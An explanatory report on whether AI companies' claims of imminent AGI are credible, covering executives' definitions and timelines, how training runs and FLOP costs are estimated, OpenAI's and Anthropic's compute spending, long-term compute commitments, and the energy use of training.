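# Are AI companies' claims of imminent AGI credible, given what they spend on training?

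## What the companies claim about AGI, and what a training run is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, traces the term to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revived the term in the 2010s. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI.

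Leaders of the largest AI companies now say AGI is a few years away, and some say it is here. Their companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, or compute. People disagree about whether that spending makes the claims more believable, partly because money is relevant to the claims in three different ways.

Heavy spending can be a sign that executives believe what they say about AGI, because a company that builds for demand only very capable AI would create stands to lose a great deal if that AI does not arrive. In an October 2025 lecture, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current methods, called the spending "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, as R&D World reports. Marcus thinks it is a bad bet. Executives may be wrong about what is coming, and they may be expecting something more modest than AGI, since the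 same data centers serve people who pay for today's products. Executives who believe AGI is close also don't all spend as much as they can. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reasons for not buying more compute than he does.

These companies also expect to build AGI through spending. Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017 and restated its argument to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. On this view, progress depends on raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that can keep scaling, and numerical stability, while clever new methods matter little. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, named compute as the biggest bottleneck in April 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻,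 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). If they are right, a growing compute budget is evidence about the technology as well as about executives' beliefs.

Critics dispute that premise. Marcus says that the link between compute and capability is an observed trend, like Moore's Law for computer chips, and that such trends end. Patel put a different objection to Amodei, paraphrasing the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He said that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the cost suggests that something is missing. Amodei granted that models need far more text than any person reads, but guessed that this does not matter, because training does for models some of what evolution did for the human brain.

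AI companies also have a motive to exaggerate, because they need money. The AI Now Institute argues that presenting AGI as always just over the horizon keeps investment flowing into large-scale computing. Jensen Huang has the most obvious interest, because he is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips. In a September 2026 post about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "AGI has arrived", and added that OpenAI had used over 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were to come online. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* treats the post as an advertisement. The news report *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* points out that OpenAI announced its timetable for an automated AI researcher on the day it completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital.

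An interest in exaggerating does not show that anyone has exaggerated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* that he would be willing to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest" and defend it to investors on safety grounds, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. That is only a promise, but OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Money is also not the only reason to talk up AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

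Total spending alone doesn't show whether a company's leaders sincerely expect AGI or need investors to expect it, because leaders in either position will spend heavily. Knowing what the money buys helps distinguish the two.

### What a training run is

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large formula. Its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine which piece of text the model produces next. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. In outline it goes like this:

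1. Engineers collect text and code and cut them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A modern dataset holds trillions of them.
2. The weights start out as random numbers. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
3. The software looks up the token that does come next and computes the error, or loss. If the model gave the right token a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*.
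4. For each weight, the software calculates which direction of change would shrink the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step that way. Steps 2 to 4 repeat across the whole dataset. Engineers call this stage pre-training.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs. A grader scores each attempt, and the software shifts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.
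6. The company tests the model, fixes the weights and releases it.

If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the average loss gives the model's perplexity. An average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has proposed it as a basis for safety thresholds.

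Amodei says that scaling up either pre-training or reinforcement learning still yields gains. He describes math contest scores as "log-linear" in the length of reinforcement learning, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points. Progress therefore looks steady on a chart with a logarithmic axis for training, while the cost of each further gain multiplies.

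Researchers give the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the total FLOP, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

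Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives the same total. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that Astra was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), as the journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. For illustration, if 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, the run would total about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 50-day run would use half that, so the chip count alone does not give the size of a run. A FLOP total also doesn't account for price or skill, since newer chips do the same arithmetic for less money and better methods reach the same loss with fewer operations.

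Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The weights no longer change, and each token takes about 2 × *N* operations, or 200 billion for the model in the example. That is tiny compared with the training run, but the total grows with use. At 100 billion tokens a day, a service built on that model would use as much computation as its pre-training in about 300 days. The same chips can often do both training and inference, and reinforcement learning includes inference as part of training, because the model must generate a great many attempts.

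Companies also use compute for research experiments. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, researchers test data mixtures, model sizes and methods in many other runs. Some of these runs fail, and some produce models that nobody outside the company sees. Brockman described one pre-training run, codenamed Spud, as drawing on "maybe two years' worth of research", according to R&D World. Research compute includes experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final runs. Some of it goes to purposes other than making models more capable. Brockman said that a large amount of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

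"Spending on training" may refer to one run of a few months or to years of research, and a figure for data centers usually covers inference too. Spending on research compute suggests more about what a company expects from future models, since inference capacity may only reflect demand for current ones. The distinction is imperfect, though, because a company that expected AGI would also want a lot of inference capacity to run it.

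### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly also defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under this second definition, a narrow product could in principle count as AGI, while a system that could do everything but earned little would not.

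Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI at the level of top experts in many fields. He describes it as "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many such systems working at once.

For Hassabis, AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He suggests testing this by giving an AI only the knowledge available up to 1901 and seeing whether it can arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Brockman expects AGI to remain "jagged", brilliant at some things and poor at others, but with a minimum level of ability high enough for almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer.

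Huang has used a far looser standard. Earlier in 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that creates a popular app worth a billion dollars before the app "kind of dies away".

That agent meets Huang's definition of AGI but not the OpenAI charter's, because one hit app is not most of the work that people are paid for. Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. An app briefly valued at a billion dollars also falls far short of the $100 billion in profits that another definition requires. If the agent's weights stay fixed after release, it cannot keep learning from experience, which Hassabis considers necessary. Whether it meets Brockman's definition would depend on how well it handled ordinary computer tasks. A headline saying that AGI has arrived therefore carries little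 information unless the reader knows whose definition it uses.

### The claims now standing

The two most recent statements came within ten days of each other. On November 22, 2026, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, said on X that superintelligence had arrived. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic researcher had just announced that he and Claude had proved it. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. On December 1, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He gave no date for AGI.

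| Speaker | Date | Wording | What the speaker means by it | Date implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | a "legitimate AI researcher" | A "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" | March 2028 | *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* |
| Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | "On the ten-year timeline I'm at 90%" | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | One to three years as his nearer estimate (2027 to early 2029); 90% by about 2035 | Patel |
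| Brockman, OpenAI | Spring 2026 | "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer, with uneven quality | "Within the next couple years", so about 2028 | R&D World |
| Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | Most people's bar for AGI | Now, or with the next model | Formosa Deportiva |
| Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | Unclear; earlier in the year, an agent that makes a billion-dollar app | Now | TechRadar |
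| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | "It's soon"; "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Musk, SpaceX | November 22, 2026 | "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived" (also printed as "Unequivocal") | Unclear | Now | El Cronista |
| Altman, OpenAI | December 1, 2026 | "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed" | A change in expectations, not AGI | End of 2027 | Business Standard |

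The speakers contradict one another, sometimes within one company. Days before Brockman welcomed the AGI era, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Huang had also recently dismissed the concept, in remarks that TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* discusses. In October, a month after Huang and Brockman had pointed to Astra, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, so by his standard they were premature. Musk has also contradicted himself. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. Two months later, he announced something that usually means more than that.

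Part of this is a difference in definitions. Brockman accepts uneven performance in an AGI, and Hassabis wants consistency, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. But estimates also change when the definition doesn't. Hassabis told the news site Axios in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. In June 2026 he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three. The middle of his predicted date range moved about four years earlier in ten months, which is a large revision to make on a single year's evidence.

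Much of the confusion in public argument comes from merging three claims that need different evidence.

Huang and Musk say outright that **AGI already exists**, and Brockman comes close to saying so. Because the claim is about present systems, people can test it now, once they have chosen a definition. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and critic of such claims, answered Musk by pointing out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. That is a fair reply to a claim of all-round superiority, but it doesn't apply to Brockman's definition, which covers only work at a computer. Spending figures add almost nothing to the assessment of this claim, because people can test a system's abilities without knowing what it cost.

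Amodei and Hassabis forecast that AGI is near, as Brockman did in the spring. Spending matters more for this claim, since a larger budget may bring the date forward. The date also determines whether the budget was sensible, because chips bought for demand in 2028 will be old by 2035. sia.ru's *Маск* reports that Musk made a similar point in response to a leaked letter to a hedge fund's investors. He wrote that AI and robots will far surpass all human activity, but that the exact timing of investment decisions matters enormously. Amodei is very confident about tasks with checkable results, such as coding, and somewhat less confident about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, where there is no quick way to check results during training.

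**AI is speeding up AI research.** OpenAI's timetable called for an AI "research intern" by September 2026, a date now past, and a fully autonomous researcher by early 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Such a system could be very good at machine learning and still fall short of AGI as Hassabis or the OpenAI charter defines it. The case for imminent AGI also assumes recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models speeds up the next by enough to outpace the rising cost of progress. Measures of this speedup are easy to misread. Amodei told Patel that having AI write 90% of the lines of code is "a very weak criterion", far short of having it complete 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and further still from needing 90% fewer engineers.

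In an essay of November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for proof that safeguards are adequate before a developer passes each new capability threshold. The company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. If the automated researcher has not appeared by March 2028, OpenAI could cite those limits as the reason, truthfully or not, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had chosen to hold back or had failed.

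## What company accounts show about spending on AI training

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute between training, research and customers, so outsiders estimate the cost of a training run from whatever they can learn about it. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by the hours the run took and by the price of renting one chip for an hour. If they know only the size of the run in FLOP, they convert operations into chip-hours first:

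cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for most models, utilization of 15% to 35% in pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00.

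The example model from earlier, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, needed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% utilization, that takes 6.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $13.5 million at $2 each. The same run costs $7 million under Denain and Wu's most favorable assumptions and $34 million under their least favorable, so price estimates for a run of known size can differ by a factor of nearly five. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price, because generating the attempts leaves the chips less busy. Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix.

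### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI, used both methods to break down what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so these are cloud bills. The totals come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded a $1 billion expense for research compute, as part of a larger cost that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, for a full cost of $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together as $5 billion of research compute. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion.

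To estimate how much of this went to final training runs, Epoch AI looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, since a model comes out some months after its training. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Using satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona and another outside estimate, Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run of 120 days on 60,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $346 million. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of that year, would have cost between $22 million and $112 million at the rates in the example above. All the final runs together come to about $480 million.

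Final runs therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and inference took 26%. The remaining two-thirds went to other research: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research compute.

That last figure could be off by a fair amount and the share would still be small. If OpenAI spread its research bill over three years instead of two, the share falls to 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole bill, it rises to 12%. If the true values for GPT-4.5 were at the top of all of Epoch AI's ranges, that model alone cost $1.19 billion, which is still less than a quarter of spending on research compute.

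The totals are less certain because they include projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as completely reliable. They are consistent with other evidence that OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and lost a great deal of money. The totals leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the true share of computing that went to serving users was higher than 26%.

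### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year is weak evidence. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which required them to publish their research compute spending. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, again allowing for a one-quarter delay.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
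|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs in dollars (share × total) | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |

In all three companies, most research compute went to something other than the final training runs of released models. How far MiniMax differs from the others is uncertain, because much of its figure depends on the training cost of one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share MiniMax spent on final runs drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs and keeps the research that led to them. MiniMax's $141 million total may also be missing a quarter,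 since Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside suppliers and omits research hardware that the company owns, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%.

These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of computation would be higher, because experiments waste more chip time when jobs fail, engineers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved twice the utilization of its other research, the 9.6% of spending that went to them would have bought about 17.5% of the operations.

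Epoch AI's method also counts a huge run that the company abandoned as "other research", just like a small experiment, although most people would call the abandoned run training. Companies that have scaled up reinforcement learning since 2024 could also be spending a larger share on final runs than they did then. For OpenAI's reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the model they started from.

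If exploration is most of the cost, a company that copies what worked elsewhere should be able to spend less on it. Denain and Wu tested this idea against their three companies. MiniMax fits the idea because it spent a higher share on final runs, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai also trails the leaders, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with wide error ranges, isn't enough to confirm or reject the idea. A follower's cheap final run doesn't prove that the leaders wasted their money, because the follower may have learned from experiments that the leaders paid for.

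### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

The technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them in June 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors describe these numbers as "reported, not filed". An auditor examined the accounts, but OpenAI has not filed them publicly with a regulator, so readers can't consult the notes that would explain what it counted under each heading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that OpenAI has moved its stock market listing to 2027, so those notes may become public soon.

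About half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. That suggests compute was a very large part of OpenAI's costs, but we can't tell from this how much of the compute was for training, because Microsoft also supplies capacity that runs ChatGPT. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving customers. Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank, provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

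OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, about $40 billion more than its operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the difference to changes in the value of financial instruments that investors can convert into shares. The same kind of charge dominates Anthropic's accounts.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026. An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before it first sells shares to the public, and the company is legally liable for what it says there. Anthropic's figures are therefore better evidence of what a leading AI developer spends than leaked accounts are.

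Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.163 billion a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure costs rose to $8.945 billion from $2.33 billion, and its operating loss narrowed to $693 million.

This revenue is money Anthropic had earned, unlike the run rates AI companies often announce, which scale up a recent period to a full year. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Hindustan Times reports that its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. Both numbers can be right when sales are growing fast, but the run rate makes the company look about twice as big as its revenue for the year does.

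The filing doesn't disclose how Anthropic allocates its chips, which it runs as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but the reported costs allow a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses them to calculate that serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about half.

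The result is close to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, in which roughly a quarter went to serving customers and most of the rest to research. But the $5.93 billion is a broader category than Epoch AI's research compute. It is a remainder that includes both training runs and Anthropic's internal use of its models, such as an engineer asking Claude to fix a billing system.

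Anthropic's figures can also be used to check outside estimates based on leaks. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and $2.7 billion to inference. A draft of the prospectus listed $7.3 billion for infrastructure and computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). The estimate was about 7% too low, which is close enough to support using leaked totals. The comparison doesn't test Epoch AI's estimates of final training runs, which depend on guesses about clusters and utilization.

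Customers now pay for much of this research. Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of its first-half revenue left after the cost of serving customers. After marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, it had about $10.7 billion, well above the $5.93 billion cost of its research compute. At least for these six months, Anthropic could cover that cost without money from investors who hope for AGI.

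In the next quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, while its compute bill rose to $9.9 billion from the $5.6 billion reported in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and said that demand had exceeded the capacity it had. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

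### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

The S-1 also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months. Of that, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares) and similar instruments.

An investor might lend a company $1 billion with the right to exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion today. If the company's valuation then rises fivefold, those shares are worth $5 billion, so the loan is worth about $5 billion to the investor. The company records that it owes $4 billion more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, even though the company has paid out no money.

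Anthropic's charge rose with its valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Amazon, by contrast, recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The charge reflects a real change for existing owners, who end up with a smaller share of a more valuable company, but it didn't pay for chips or training. The operating loss made up less than 1% of the $80.7 billion, most of which reflects the rise in Anthropic's valuation rather than the cost of pursuing AGI.

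Whether Anthropic was profitable in that half-year depends on the measure. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and that Anthropic also gives an "adjusted" profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes stock-based pay. The timing of customer and supplier payments raised the cash figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On that count, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of outside money on top of what customers paid.

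### Spending, capital expenditure and commitments

Reports on AI often list three kinds of financial figures together. An expense is the cost of what a company used in a given period, such as the $8.95 billion of compute. Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last, mainly data centers and chips. The company pays for these upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the assets' life, so $10 billion of chips with a five-year life appears as an expense of $2 billion a year. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for capacity in the future.

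When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, the purchase is Microsoft's capital expenditure and the rent is OpenAI's expense, so adding the two counts the same chips twice. In a more complicated deal that Cape Fear Advisors describe, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. A careless tally could count that money as a loan, a purchase, a guarantee and a lease.

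The industry's capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the development and running of the most advanced models. This total is therefore an even less reliable measure of training spending than the developers' own bills.

Commitments produce the most confusing numbers. These are the deals that Anthropic described in its October filing, as Tom's Hardware lists them:

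| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Google and others (further chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
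| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | More than $20 billion, no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

The figures in the table total between $782 billion and $807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at an upper figure of $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). This total combines minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates.

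Lower totals include fewer commitments. Hindustan Times reports that Bloomberg's $417 billion covers agreements Anthropic had signed since the end of 2025. It leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion of further chips. *Fortune* included those chips and got $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News. UA.News's date for the $417 billion, December 31, 2025, is hard to believe, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion on that day and the large Google and Amazon contracts began in April and May 2026.

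CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that in September, Reuters counted at least $518 billion in deals with six partners, based on an earlier draft, and that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of this or would owe it regardless of use. Some of the deals then grew. For example, the maximum for the SpaceX contract rose from $84.5 billion in that draft to $120.5 billion in the October filing.

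Anthropic left its total blank in October and filled it in on November 2, at $895.4 billion. According to Hindustan Times, this figure excludes the further chips and the AMD deal, neither of which has a fixed price. Including them brings the total above $1 trillion. The other seven deals in the table come to only $637 billion. Contracts that the October filing mentioned without describing, and any signed since, presumably make up most of the difference between that and the $895.4 billion.

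Anthropic pays for its commitments as suppliers make the capacity available, so they are not debts it already owes. Some are still firm. If Anthropic spends less with Google than the agreed minimum, it must pay the difference. The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, Anthropic could end it by paying for roughly three more months. At the full-delivery price of about $3.1 billion a month, that would be about $9 billion, compared with the $120.5 billion that the tallies list for the contract.

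The total also covers many years. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion is about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter pace, and slightly more than a year's revenue at the same pace. Anthropic has enough money to pay it. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

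The later years depend on growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, and says the slower third quarter may mean demand is nearing saturation. Anthropic attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips, and its purchase of expensive short-term capacity is consistent with that. But customers and researchers share the same chips, so a shortage could come from heavy research as well as heavy customer demand.

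### How much reaches a single run

Most of the money in these accounts pays for experiments, serving customers and future capacity, so the totals are a poor guide to the cost of any one training run. If Anthropic's final training runs took the same share of research compute as those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion across all its models in the first half of 2026, or 6% to 15% of its compute bill. This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic may well differ from the other three companies, and its own use of Claude inflates the figure this estimate starts from.

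Hardware counts suggest the same thing. Based on the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed for its data centers, Epoch AI estimates that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The cluster that Epoch AI thinks trained GPT-4.5 would be 2% to 6% of that. Newer models have used larger clusters, but a company can also add many chips without using more of them in its largest training run. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill grew by more than 75% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but outsiders can't tell from that whether its largest training run grew.

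## Energy and water use of AI training

Outsiders can use AI companies' electricity use to check the scale of training without depending on accounting rules. Power plants, substations and cooling equipment are also hard to hide. But companies rarely publish how much energy a training run uses, so outsiders have to estimate it much as they estimate its cost.

### Estimating the energy of a run

energy = FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600) × power per chip

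The useful operations per second are the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilization. The power includes the chip's share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and accounts for 1.4 kilowatts:

1. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 3.5 × 10¹⁴ gives about 1.43 × 10¹² chip-seconds.
2. Dividing by 3,600 gives 397 million chip-hours.
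3. Multiplying by 1.4 kilowatts gives 556 million kilowatt-hours, or about 560 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The speed in this example is about 35% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed, and 35% is the top of the range that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training. At 15%, the bottom of that range, the run would take 936 million chip-hours and use about 1,300 GWh. The real increase in energy use would be smaller, because a chip draws less power while waiting for data.

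Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. That is the same amount of compute as the run in the example, but it estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, a little over half of the example's total.

| | Worked example | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 397 million | 246 million |
| Average power per chip, including cooling | 1.4 kW | 1.28 kW |
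| Electricity | About 560 GWh | About 310 GWh |

The power assumptions are similar. Epoch AI started from the H100's maximum draw of 0.7 kilowatts, multiplied it by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and took three-quarters of the result because average draw during training is below the maximum. Most of the gap comes from the chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated these from what it knew about the training run for the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, rather than from the FLOP total.

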